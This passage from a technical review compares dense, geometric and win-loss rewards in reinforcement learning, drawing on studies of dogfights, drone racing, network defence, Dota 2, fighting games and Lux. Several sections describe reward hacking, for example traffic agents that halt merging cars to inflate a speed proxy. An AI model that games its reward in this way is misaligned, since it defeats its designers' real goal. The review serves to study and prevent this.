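This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a geometric reward gives the following returns in the dogfight:

| Policy | Win-loss return | Geometric return |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets a quick kill | 1 | 10 |
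| Chases until time runs out | 0 | 9 |
| Always loses | −1 | 0 |
| Gets a quick kill 70% of the time and loses 30% | 0.4 | 7 |

The two rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But the fourth policy is better than the chase under the win-loss reward and worse under the geometric one, so the rewards are hackable. An agent must win more than 90% of its attacks for attacking to earn more geometric reward than chasing, compared with only half under the win-loss reward. Only a value of 5 for the chase avoids every reversal of this kind, and the geometric reward is then the win-loss reward on a different scale.

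Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the set of policies includes every small change in action probabilities around some policy, then an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The same result holds when the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

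For a finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies slightly differently than the true reward does, for example by treating two unequal policies as equal. The set of all deterministic policies is one such set. But most current methods learn action probabilities that can vary continuously, so this exception rarely helps a designer.

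The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and a single learning agent. In a game, it therefore applies only while the opponent's policy is fixed, and a proxy that is safe against one opponent could be hackable against another.

Potential-based shaping fits the theorem because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most other geometric terms change the ranking somewhere, but training may still go well. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked. In the table, the quick kill is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that learned to do it reliably would do well under both.

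### Stronger agents can do worse

Pan and colleagues tested how often reward hacking happens. They built nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and for the video game *Riverraid*, then trained agents of different strengths, mainly by varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, stronger agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the decline was sudden.

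In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which left the people in them stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving quickly.

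A reward for staying behind an opponent could fail in the same way. An early agent that loses the position after two seconds gains little by not shooting, but a skilled agent that can hold it for fifty seconds can collect far more reward that way. Tests on early agents would therefore miss the problem. In self-play the opponent also improves, which might make long chases harder. The simulations used by Pan and colleagues had no learning opponent, so they do not show whether this would offset the agent's own improvement.

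A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy return was highest. It was usually positive both times, even where hacking occurred.

Varying only one measure of an agent's strength can also miss a problem. Changing the network size revealed no problem with a *Riverraid* proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy of this kind, the true return rose at first and then fell.

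They also tried to detect hacking automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had judged acceptable. Each of their three main detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A designer who can measure wins directly should do so throughout training instead of relying on unusual behaviour as a warning.

### Guarantees relative to a reference policy

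Since almost every useful proxy is hackable in the strict sense, later work uses a less demanding definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and defines reward hacking as training on the proxy that produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Suppose no dogfight ends in a draw and the base policy wins half its fights against a fixed opponent. A geometric reward that produces a 45% win rate has led to hacking, while one that produces 55% has not, even if training on wins and losses would have reached 70%.

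*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove a guarantee for rewards corrected with feedback. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. An agent that has not learned the best policy could still earn less. The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy is weak. If the reference policy wins 20% of its fights, a corrected reward whose best policy wins 25% satisfies the guarantee.

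## Choosing between geometric, win-loss and mixed rewards

Analysing a reward's incentives shows only what it might teach. Finding out what it does teach requires training agents on different rewards and comparing them on a measure that favours none of the rewards, such as races won. The few studies that have done this seem to disagree. In drone racing and network defence, rewards that their designers call sparse produced better agents than dense ones. In the video game Dota 2, a win-loss reward worked slowly, and in a set of fighting games it hardly worked at all. Much of the disagreement arises because "sparse" describes a reward that arrives about once a second in one study and once per match in another.

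### Drone racing, alone and against an opponent

Pasumarti and colleagues trained four policies for small racing drones, one for each combination of reward (dense or sparse) and setting (alone or against another learning drone). The dense reward gave credit for progress towards the next gate, and its two-drone version also rewarded gaining ground on the opponent while the two were close. The sparse reward, described earlier, gave points for passing gates and for finishing a lap in the lead.

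Gates make up more of the reward than the label suggests. Both tracks have six gate passes per lap, so a drone that leads throughout earns 60 points for gates and 50 for the lap, while one that trails throughout still earns 30. A fatal crash subtracts 2 points. When a drone flies alone, the same reward only encourages it to get round the track.

In the first test, the two solo policies flew 50 runs of three laps on each track, with and without obstacles. The obstacles forced a drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it. The drones could not see the obstacles and had to learn the obstacles' locations from their own position on the track.

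| Track | Dense reward: runs finished | Lap time | Sparse reward: runs finished | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemniscate (figure of eight) | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Lemniscate with obstacles | 0% | none finished | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | none finished | 0% | 10.08 s |

For a lone drone on clear tracks, the dense reward was the better choice, since the sparse reward made laps 11–13% slower. With obstacles, the dense policies never completed a lap. The sparse policy handled obstacles on the easier track but completed only a few isolated laps on the harder one.

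All four policies then raced each other, with 50 simulated races per pairing on each track. The policy trained with the sparse reward and an opponent won 91.17% of its races on average. This average overstates its racing ability, because in five of the twelve combinations of opponent and track layout, the opponent could not finish the course. The results on clear tracks are more informative. There it beat the solo dense policy in all 50 races on the lemniscate and 42 of 50 on the complex track, although the dense policy was at its best on both. On the complex track, it also averaged 5.9 m/s against a live opponent, compared with 5.0 m/s for the solo dense policy in its own test.

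Its lowest win rates, both on the clear lemniscate, were 62% against the solo sparse policy and 66% against the dense policy trained with an opponent. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these low rates largely to opponents that collided with it or flew in ways it had not encountered in training.

The experiment tested each reward with and without an opponent, and neither the sparse reward nor the opponent alone was enough on every track. On the complex track with obstacles, the sparse reward failed without an opponent and the dense reward failed with one. Only the sparse reward with an opponent produced a policy that could finish. The comparison favours policies trained in pairs, because such training yields two policies and Pasumarti and colleagues kept whichever had earned more reward. That selection might add a few percentage points, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between finishing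 and never finishing.

### A wrong optimum or stuck learning

The dense policies could have failed at the obstacles for two reasons. The best policy under the progress reward may be to stop at an obstacle, in which case more training would not help. Or the best policy may be to go around the obstacle, and the agent never found it. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute both problems to the reward, writing that it discourages a drone from moving away from a gate and constrains exploration.

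When a drone is rewarded for progress towards a gate, the discount factor γ can determine whether it flies round an obstacle or stops in front of it. Suppose the drone has to back off by 1 m to clear the obstacle, needs 25 control steps (half a second) to get back to its old distance from the gate, and then flies the last 3 m at 4 m/s. With a reward of 1 per metre of progress and γ = 0.99, it loses 1 by backing off and regains 0.78 after discounting, a net loss of 0.22. The last 3 m add about 1.9, so going round is clearly better than stopping. With γ = 0.9, the net loss is 0.93 and the last 3 m add only 0.05, so the drone does better to stay where it is.

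At the high discount factors usual in this kind of work, the optimal policy is probably sound and learning got stuck before reaching it. An agent that tries a small movement away from the gate loses reward immediately and gets the gain only after completing the whole detour.

The collision counts only partly fit this. On the lemniscate with obstacles, the dense policy hit gates and obstacles 175 times in 50 runs. On the complex track with obstacles, it hit none but never finished a lap. It may have learned to stay away from the obstacles, or it may have hit the ground or flown out of bounds, which the count excludes.

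The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, but a designer could do so with little extra work by using the dense reward to score recorded flights by the successful policy. If those flights score higher than flights by the policy trained on the dense reward, then that policy had not found the optimum of its reward.

### Races with real drones

Pasumarti and colleagues also flew the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training, racing each pair three times on the clear lemniscate. The sparse competitive policy beat the solo dense policy, but the two tied on average win rate because the sparse policy drew all three races against the dense competitive policy. The dense competitive policy had transferred badly and lost to every other opponent, but its odd flying made the sparse policy crash, twice when the sparse policy had a clear lead.

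On the complex track, the sparse competitive policy won two of three races against the solo dense policy, and the third was a draw. Three races are weak evidence, because if two equally good drones raced three times with no draws, each would have a 50% chance of winning at least two.

The flight measurements are somewhat stronger evidence. Average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 m/s for the solo dense policy and 0.43 m/s for the sparse competitive policy. The sparse competitive policy was also the only one to complete the lemniscate with real obstacles. These two policies differ in both reward and training partner, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the reward made the difference. Training with an opponent was evidently not enough, though, because the dense competitive policy also trained with one and transferred worst.

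### Network defence: five rewards on one scale

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks and scored every agent by the number of compromised machines, regardless of its training reward. The count includes machines that the attacker compromises and the defender restores within the same step, which the simulators' own rewards miss. Each reward had 25 independent training runs per configuration, and each policy played 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps.

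Most of the experiments used Yawning Titan, a simulator in which an attacker enters at one end of a chain of machines and spreads along it. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. Bates and colleagues varied both the number of machines, from 2 to 50, and which side moved first. They then repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, which simulates an office network of 13 machines in three zones, with an operational server as the attacker's target. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The table gives the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better.

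| Reward | Payment per step in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | Not used | Not used |
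| Complex dense negative | The same, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In MiniCAGE, the positive reward also requires that the attacker be confined to ordinary users' machines. The negative reward applies when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and the complex reward is the simulator's standard reward.

In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards with a positive part performed best by a wide margin. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with each of them found the best possible policy, and none of the runs with a dense reward did. The gap was small in networks of two machines and grew with network size.

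None of these is a win-loss reward. A defender that keeps the network clean receives the sparse positive reward at every step, as the hiders in hide-and-seek did for staying out of sight. The sparse positive reward differs from the dense rewards in being all or nothing rather than graded.

The result for the dense negative reward is the most surprising, because −1 for each compromised machine is nearly the same quantity as the score. A wrong goal can hardly explain why its agents let the attacker hold three times as many machines as the best sparse agents did. The reward totals suggest that learning got stuck, and the evidence for this is much clearer than in drone racing. When the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse positive reward learned to restore a machine at every step, which left the network clean after each of the 100 steps. That behaviour would earn 0 under the dense negative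 reward, the highest possible total, but the agents trained on that reward averaged −493.

The complex dense reward subtracts 0.5 for restoring a machine, so the same behaviour would score −50. Agents trained on that reward averaged −658. In both cases, the dense agents would have scored higher on their own reward by copying the sparse agents.

The sparse negative reward had the opposite fault. With the attacker moving first, agents trained with it averaged a total reward of 0, the best possible score, even though about nine machines were compromised at any time. They had learned to prevent total defeat and had no reason to do better. Bates and colleagues add that the signal weakens as the defence improves, because the agent receives the penalty less often. A dogfight reward of −1 for being shot down and 0 for everything else would have the same problem, because an aircraft that learned to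 run away would already get the highest possible reward and have no reason to learn anything more.

The reason the dense agents got stuck is less clear. One possible cause is the size of the dense penalty, which can reach −50 per step in a 50-machine network. When Bates and colleagues added constants to the sparse positive reward, learning initially suffered badly. PPO limits the size of each update, and large errors in the value estimates used up most of that limit, leaving little room to improve the policy. After they gave the value function and the policy separate networks and update limits, and tuned some settings, the constants mattered much less.

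The same problem could have hurt performance with the dense rewards, although the rewards ranked similarly when agents used a deep Q-network, which learns differently. Dividing the dense penalty by the number of machines would test this explanation directly. A reward of +1 for each clean machine did about as badly as −1 for each compromised one, so the minus sign is not the cause.

### Where the sparse advantage shrinks

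In MiniCAGE, agents trained with the sparse positive reward had only 0.12 fewer compromised machines than those trained with the standard dense reward, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse-reward agents did clearly worse, with 3.11 compromised machines against 2.02. This does not fit well with the paper's general advice that sparse rewards lead to safer policies.

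The two kinds of agent also failed in different places. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times for agents trained with the standard reward, which subtracts 10 for each disruption. But the sparse agents kept the attacker mostly on ordinary users' machines, whereas the standard agents let it gain high-level access to more important machines about 22 times per episode and to the server itself about 8 times. Bates and colleagues consider it untenable to leave an attacker that close to the target. An operator whose priority is keeping the server running might still prefer the standard agents. The choice between these two rewards therefore depends partly on what the operator wants to protect, and can't be made just by counting compromised machines.

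Both simulators use scripted attackers. The one in Yawning Titan attacks on 90% of its turns and otherwise waits, and the one in MiniCAGE takes the shortest route to the server. Neither adapts when the defence changes, so the results don't show how well these rewards would work in self-play. Episodes also start with the network clean or nearly so, so even an untrained defender collects the positive reward for a few steps and can learn to keep earning it. Bates and colleagues give this as one reason for their results and do not claim that sparse rewards are always better. In a dogfight that starts with the aircraft facing each other, an untrained agent doesn't get this early reward.

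### Learning from wins alone in Dota 2

The largest test of a true win-loss reward is an older side experiment from the training of OpenAI Five, the 2019 Dota 2 system whose many small rewards were described earlier. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team switched off all of those rewards and rewarded agents only for the result of the game.

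On the TrueSkill rating scale used here, random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. A 10-point lead means winning about 85% of games. The win-loss agent reached 155, while a scripted program that could beat beginners scored about 100. The win-loss agent learned much more slowly than an agent with the full set of rewards. It also played the opening less well than the fights near the end, as expected if credit reaches late decisions first.

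Berner and colleagues also had to change the discount factor. A game lasts about 45 minutes and contains about 20,000 decisions. The shaped agent discounted rewards over a horizon of 180 seconds, which would shrink the value of a win to about 0.0000003 at the first decision. For the win-loss agent they set the horizon to one hour, which makes the same win worth about 0.47. Longer horizons make value estimates noisier, so some of the slowdown may come from the horizon and not directly from the missing rewards. A designer who moves to a win-loss reward in such a long game has to accept both the longer horizon and the missing rewards.

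The experiment also shows that the additional rewards, which the same paper describes as important for successful training, were not necessary for learning to play. They were important for speed, and may have been important for reaching a champion's level within a practical training budget.

### Fighting games and the missing discount factor

The counter-evidence is that FightLadder's baseline algorithms, as mentioned earlier, failed to learn from wins and losses. Li and colleagues give no figures for those runs, so it is hard to tell how completely the algorithms failed or why.

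The discount factor is one possible explanation for the failed runs. Li and colleagues list γ = 0.94 for their main experiments, with one decision every eight frames in Street Fighter II. At 60 frames per second, a win 30 seconds away is 225 decisions away, so it is discounted to less than a millionth of its value. They do not state that the failed runs used this setting. If they did, almost any algorithm would have had trouble learning, and a higher discount factor would have been the first thing to try.

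The studies also differed in computing power. Li and colleagues trained all their agents on one server with 192 processor cores and eight graphics processors. For their smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues' standard set-up had 6,400 processor cores to run games and 128 graphics processors.

The damage reward that replaced the win-loss reward solved the immediate problem but has its own bias. In Street Fighter II, it weights damage dealt three times as heavily as damage received. If both players land a blow worth 10 points, each earns 3 × 10 − 10 = 20, before a common scaling factor. A player that deals 40 points of damage and takes 100 also earns 20, until the penalty for losing the round is applied. The reward therefore tracks winning less closely than it would with equal weights, and it rewards both sides for trading blows.

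When Li and colleagues trained new opponents specifically to beat agents trained this way, the opponents won 88–100% of the time. Human players could also win fairly consistently by guarding and kicking low at the right moment. Without comparable agents trained on wins alone, we can't tell whether the reward contributed to these weaknesses. The self-play robots that Gleave and colleagues exploited had similar ones.

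### What the studies compared

The results conflict much less once the rewards are sorted by how often they arrive.

| Study | The reward it calls sparse, or win-loss | How often it arrives | Result compared with a denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasumarti and colleagues | Gates passed and laps led | About every 0.9 s | Slower laps alone on clear tracks, better with obstacles or an opponent |
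| Bates and colleagues | Clean network | Every step while clean | Much better in one simulator, slightly better on average in the other |
| Berner and colleagues | Game won or lost | Once in about 45 minutes | Much slower, but well above a scripted player |
| Straka and colleagues | Game won or lost | Once in about 730 turns | 150 Elo points behind after 24 hours, 90 after 48 |
| Li and colleagues | Round won or lost | Once per round | Did not learn to play well |

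In the three studies that tested a reward for the result alone, agents trained on it never learned faster than agents trained on the denser reward. In both cases where "sparse" rewards succeeded, the rewards were intermediate. They were given often, for events close to the goal, and didn't specify how to bring those events about. One rewarded a drone for passing gates, all of which it must pass to win, and the other rewarded a network defender for a clean network, which is its aim. Neither gave partial credit for a better angle or a shorter distance.

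Rewards for milestones on the way to a win are worth looking for before a designer turns to geometric rewards. In Dota 2, destroying an enemy building is such a milestone, because a team has to break through some of the buildings to win and can destroy each of them only once. The closest equivalent in a dogfight is probably a hit on the opponent, but beginners rarely land one, and not all games have milestones that a beginner can reach.

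Air combat still lacks a comparison as clean as the one from the drone races. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* used one mixed reward throughout, Toubman compared only rewards given at the end of a fight, and Greco compared only dense ones.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A win-loss reward needs decisive results from the start. Before training, a designer can check for them by having untrained agents play each other a thousand times and counting the games that someone wins. If one dogfight in 500 ends in a kill, 10,000 fights averaging 600 decisions each will produce only 20 decisive results, and the agents will need more than a win-loss reward. *GameSmith* used a similar check to choose text games for its language models. In backgammon, by contrast, even random players finish with a winner. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*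 reports that TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing itself, needed 300,000 games to beat another program and 1.5 million to beat a grandmaster. Some researchers credit its success more to the dynamics of backgammon than to its learning method.

Changing the starting setup can help agents learn without a new reward. Straka and colleagues moved the bases closer together, and the network defenders started from a clean network. The equivalent in a dogfight is to start many episodes with one aircraft already near a firing position and to widen the range of starts as the agents improve. This leaves the win-loss reward unchanged, so it is usually worth trying before adding geometric terms.

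Whether the opponent learns matters nearly as much. Self-play keeps producing both wins and losses as long as fights remain decisive, and the drone races suggest that an opponent can also push an agent to find manoeuvres it would not find alone. However, geometric terms in self-play can lead to mutual farming. Against a strong scripted opponent, a dense reward may be the only signal that distinguishes one loss from another.

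The more decisions an episode contains, the more discounting reduces the value of a win at the end. A win 600 decisions away is worth almost nothing at γ = 0.99, as calculated earlier, but 0.55 at γ = 0.999. If the higher setting makes learning too noisy, the designer can shorten the horizon by having the agent decide less often. Holding each decision for half a second turns 600 decisions into 120, and a win at the end is then worth 0.30 even at γ = 0.99. The resulting control may be too coarse for aiming a gun but acceptable for choosing a manoeuvre.

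Shaping matters less with enough computing power. The shaped agents' shrinking lead in Generals.io suggests, though from only two measurements, that much of the benefit was faster early learning. A team that can train for only a few days on one machine may never get past the stage at which shaping helps. For such a team, a well-tested dense reward with a slightly wrong optimum can still produce a better agent than a correct reward that needs more training than the team can run.

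How well a geometric reward stands in for winning depends on the task. In a pursuit task like the one in *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*, the goal is itself geometric, so a win-loss reward would discard information. In a fight that ends with a kill, a designer can test the geometric reward on recorded fights by checking how well the score at, for example, 20 seconds predicts the winner. If it predicts no better than chance, an agent trained on it will learn little about winning.

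A geometric score can predict success well and still mislead the agent. Distance to the next gate surely predicts how soon a drone will get there on most of a track, but it misled the drones at the obstacles. The designer should also look for winning moves that temporarily lower the score, such as the defensive manoeuvres that Toubman discussed. Even if such moves are common, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but the agent may still get stuck before learning it.

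A mixed reward suits the many tasks where wins are possible but rare and the geometry is informative but imperfect. Its main danger is that the dense rewards can add up to more than the reward for winning. Berner and colleagues gave 5 points for a win and 6 for destroying a barracks, an important enemy building, but they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Forty minutes into a game, a barracks was worth about 0.8 points, much less than a win. They introduced the scaling for another reason, to stop the larger rewards of the late game from outweighing those of the early game.

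In the dogfight, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with γ = 0.995, and an aircraft gets behind its opponent with 500 steps left. If it receives a reward of g for each step it stays there, following until time runs out is worth about 184g. An immediate, certain kill is worth more if g is below 0.0054. If the attack succeeds only 70% of the time and otherwise ends in a loss, its expected value is 0.4, so attacking is better only if g is below 0.0022.

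A dense reward that small can still guide an untrained agent. Many training programs rescale the learning signal to a standard size, as those of Berner and colleagues and Li and colleagues do in different ways. While no agent is winning, the signal comes only from differences in position, and rescaling makes them large enough to drive learning. Once kills become common, the win-loss reward outweighs the geometric one. A designer who wants the geometric reward to have no influence by then has to remove it during training.

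## Using a dense reward early and removing it later

A designer can anneal a dense reward by lowering its weight to zero on a schedule during training. After that, only the win-loss reward defines the goal, even if the dense reward encouraged different behavior. The dense reward can still affect the agent's later behavior, because training continues from the policy the agent has already learned.

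### The formula and one step of the schedule

Bansal and colleagues used annealing for the simulated wrestlers and penalty takers described earlier. In an episode that ends at step T, the agent receives

αsₜ at each step t before T, and αs_T + (1 − α)R at step T,

where sₜ is the dense reward, R is the reward for the result and α is the weight on the dense reward. They lowered α in a straight line to zero over 500 iterations of training, or 1,000 in kick-and-defend, the penalty-taking game. In each iteration they collected 409,600 steps of experience and then updated the policy.

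In sumo, a humanoid wrestler's dense reward is 5 for staying upright, or −5 after a fall, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and penalties for effort and impact. If a wrestler is upright and one unit from the centre, then s = 4, ignoring the penalties. If α starts at 1, it is 1 − 200/500 = 0.6 at iteration 200. The reward is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for an ordinary step and 2.4 + 0.4 × 1000 = 402.4 for a winning last step. One iteration later, α is 0.598 and the rewards for the same steps are 2.392 and 404.392.

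Each change is tiny, but together they reverse which behaviour has the higher return. The table gives the discounted return (γ = 0.995) for a wrestler that wins after 100 steps and for one that stands still until a draw, assumed to come after 500 steps. A draw gives each wrestler a reward of −1000, the same as a loss.

| Iteration | α | Wins after 100 steps | Stands still until a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
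| 0 | 1 | 315 | 735 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 373 | 571 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 432 | 408 |
| 500 | 0 | 606 | −82 |

Early in training, the wrestlers therefore get most of their reward for staying on their feet. Winning becomes the better choice at about iteration 190, after they have had almost 80 million steps to learn to stand.

### What agents learned when the dense reward stayed

To test the schedule, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of the dense reward and the win-loss reward throughout training. They then matched these agents against annealed ones in sumo and kick-and-defend, and averaged the win rates over 800 games at various points in training. In kick-and-defend, they tested an annealed kicker against a defender trained without annealing, and the reverse.

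The annealed agents won by a clear margin and learned from less experience. They trained on the dense reward for only about 10–15% of a typical run. Without annealing, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend. The kicker trained without annealing carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which an annealed defender easily stopped.

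The sumo result makes sense given the rewards. Under the plain sum, standing still until a draw gives 735 − 82 = 653 in the example above. A wrestler that attacks and settles the match after 100 steps gets 315 from the dense reward, plus 606 for a win or minus 606 for a loss. Attacking gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of winning is above 78%, compared with 43% under the win-loss reward alone. Two equally good wrestlers each win half the time, so under the sum both learn to stand still.

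The experiment does not show how much of the gap came directly from the reward. Agents trained without annealing also faced less skilled opponents throughout, because their practice partners barely fought. A constant but much smaller dense reward might also have done better. Bansal and colleagues did find the dense phase crucial, because agents rewarded only for the result from the start could not find their first wins.

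### What later work confirmed and qualified

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test since that 2017 study, in *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition*. They used Lux, a game in which two teams gather fuel and build cities for 360 turns, and the team with more city tiles at the end wins.

Training had three phases. The first, dense phase rewarded gains in workers, city tiles, research and fuel. The middle phase gave a reward only at the end of the game, equal to the square root of the lead in city tiles, so a lead of one tile gave a reward of 1 and a lead of 25 gave a reward of 5. The last phase gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The table shows win rates on small maps against the program that had won a public Lux contest.

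| Phases used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Win-loss only | 0% |
| Dense only | about 50% |
| Dense, then win-loss | about 70% |
| Dense, then margin of victory | 85% |
| All three | above 90% |

This supports the earlier result that agents needed the dense reward to get started and did better once it was removed. How it is removed also matters, since agents that switched directly from the dense reward to wins and losses improved more slowly and performed worse at the end. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) reports a similar benefit in designing short quantum circuits, a task with no opponent. Training first on the distance to a solution and then only on reaching it worked better than training on the distance throughout.

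However, a dense phase is not always necessary, since the drone racers and the best Generals.io agent were trained without one. In the smaller Generals.io comparison, Straka and colleagues found that after 48 hours the best agent trained on wins alone already outranked two of the four shaped agents. An earlier team had reported the opposite for the same game. Their shaped agent won 71.9% of games against an unshaped one, which had become too aggressive and easy to exploit. Both teams used potential-based shaping, which leaves the equilibria unchanged, so neither had to remove it to recover the original game.

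### When to start and how fast to go

Bansal and colleagues lowered α on a fixed schedule from the start of training. This is simple, but α reaches zero on schedule even if the agents still cannot walk. The alternative is to wait until the agents show enough skill. Van Hamersveld and colleagues did this with the difficulty of their interception task. They tested the drone every 1,000 episodes and moved to the next of ten stages once it caught 75% of its targets. The same kind of test could determine when to lower α.

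In self-play, an agent would never reach a target win rate of 75%, because two copies of it each win about half of their decisive games however good they are. A designer could instead wait to lower the dense reward's weight, α, until, say, 30% of fights end in a kill or the agent reliably beats a fixed opponent. If decisive fights are still rare when α gets low, the agent again gets too little feedback to learn from, which is the problem the dense reward was meant to solve.

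How fast to remove the dense reward should depend on the relative size of the two rewards. Suppose a sumo win were worth 1 instead of 1000, and a draw or loss −1, with the dense reward unchanged. Standing still would then earn more reward than a quick win until α fell below about 0.0016. A linear schedule over 500 iterations lowers α by 0.002 at a time, so the goal would change abruptly at the last iteration. Multiplying α by 0.98 at each iteration would avoid this, since α would pass the critical value after about 320 iterations and change by only 2% at a time around it.

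Switching rewards suddenly is risky partly because the value function is still fitted to the old reward. If α drops from 1 to 0 in one step, the wrestler's value function still predicts a return of about 735 for standing still, but the return is now −82. Until the agent relearns these estimates, updates based on them can damage skills such as balance. Freezing the policy for a while and training the value function on the new reward should reduce the problem.

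### How to tell that skill is collapsing

The training reward is a poor measure of progress while α is changing. In the sumo example, the highest available return falls from 735 to 606 as the wrestler goes from standing still to winning, so the return may fall even as the wrestler improves. The win rate against the current training partner is also a poor measure, because both sides can get worse together.

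It is safer to play the agent regularly against a fixed set of opponents, including a copy saved just before α began to fall. With 800 games per test, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points. A drop of five points between two tests is about twice the standard error of the difference, which justifies another test but doesn't prove a collapse. Basic failures often increase before the win rate drops. In the dogfight, these would be crashes, stalls and fights in which neither aircraft reaches a firing position.

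Saved copies of the agent also limit the damage if its skill collapses after α falls. The designer can go back to the last good copy, raise α again and lower it more slowly. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) found that self-play against a pool of past agents, with no schedule for introducing them, broke down after about ten million steps in a card game. A schedule that moved from random opponents to the pool and then to self-play avoided the breakdown. Separately, the study tested the agent every million steps and kept the best version, in case further training made it worse. van Hamersveld and colleagues also start each new stage from the best policy so far, not the latest.

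### Why old habits persist

An agent learns only from what it tries, so a kicker that always carries the ball produces no data about kicking. If its policy has become less random during the dense phase, it may never kick by accident. Removing the reward for staying close to the ball makes carrying less rewarding, but it doesn't help the agent discover a better alternative.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out how severe this can be in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*. In the simplest version of their model, an agent learns a single number, such as an aiming angle, and earns almost no sparse reward unless its choice is close to the target. Its learning time depends on the distance between its average choice and the target, divided by a width that combines the target's size with the randomness of its choices.

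By the formula, an agent trained on a win-loss reward takes about 46 times as long to get within a tenth of a width if it starts four widths away rather than two. With a dense reward, it takes only 23% longer. The width includes the agent's own randomness, so a policy that became precise during the dense phase has a narrower target once that phase ends. This is a reason to keep some randomness in the policy until the dense reward is removed.

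The model also produces "quitting", in which an agent can settle on doing nothing because effort is penalized and the reward for success is far away. So a designer who removes a reward for approaching the opponent but keeps the penalties for fuel use and hard turns may end up with an aircraft that avoids the fight. In the formula of Bansal and colleagues, sₜ includes the penalties for effort and impact, so they fade out together with the bonuses.

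A weak opponent can also let a habit learned under the dense reward persist. Carrying the ball works against a defender that only stands upright, so a kicker that faces no better defender gets little training signal to change. Older versions in the opponent pool can make this worse, since many date from the dense phase.

Evidence from single-agent tasks suggests that switching from a dense to a sparse reward does little by itself to help an agent escape a poor solution. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) mapped how an agent's loss, the quantity that training minimises, changes as its parameters vary. In a grid world, moving from a sparse to a dense reward made the local minima shallower, while moving from dense to sparse had little effect. This finding concerns the shape of the loss and does not show how the switch affects win rates.

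Agents can also unlearn habits. The Lux agents of Chen and colleagues at first built more cities than they could fuel, and the cities collapsed at night. Later in training, they matched growth to their fuel supply and spent their reserves on extra city tiles near the end of the game. Bad habits like overbuilding lose games directly, which probably makes them easier to unlearn than a habit that does no harm against familiar opponents.

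### Homotopy training in air combat

A homotopy is a continuous change from one problem into another. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, used this idea to move from an easy version of a dogfight to the original one. Their reward is

R + qE,

where R is the original reward, E is a geometric penalty for poor angles and distance, and q falls from 1 to 0 in 100 equal steps. Unlike in the formula of Bansal and colleagues, the original reward keeps its full weight throughout.

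At each value of q, the agent trains until its learning levels off. The program fits a line to the last 10,000 recorded policy gradients, which measure how the policy is changing, and lowers q by 0.01 when the line is nearly flat. The agent then continues training from the same policy. This adapts the schedule to the agent's progress, but a flat line can also mean that the agent is stuck.

Zhu and colleagues claim that a continuous path links the solution of the easy problem to that of the original, and that sufficiently small steps will follow it. Their proof assumes that a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank at every solution, which in effect rules out whole families of equivalent solutions. The neural networks they used have such families, because doubling the weights into one of their hidden units and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. The equations they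 solve also hold at local optima, so even if the path exists, it may not lead to the best policy. The proof therefore gives a reason to take small steps, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the trained agents.

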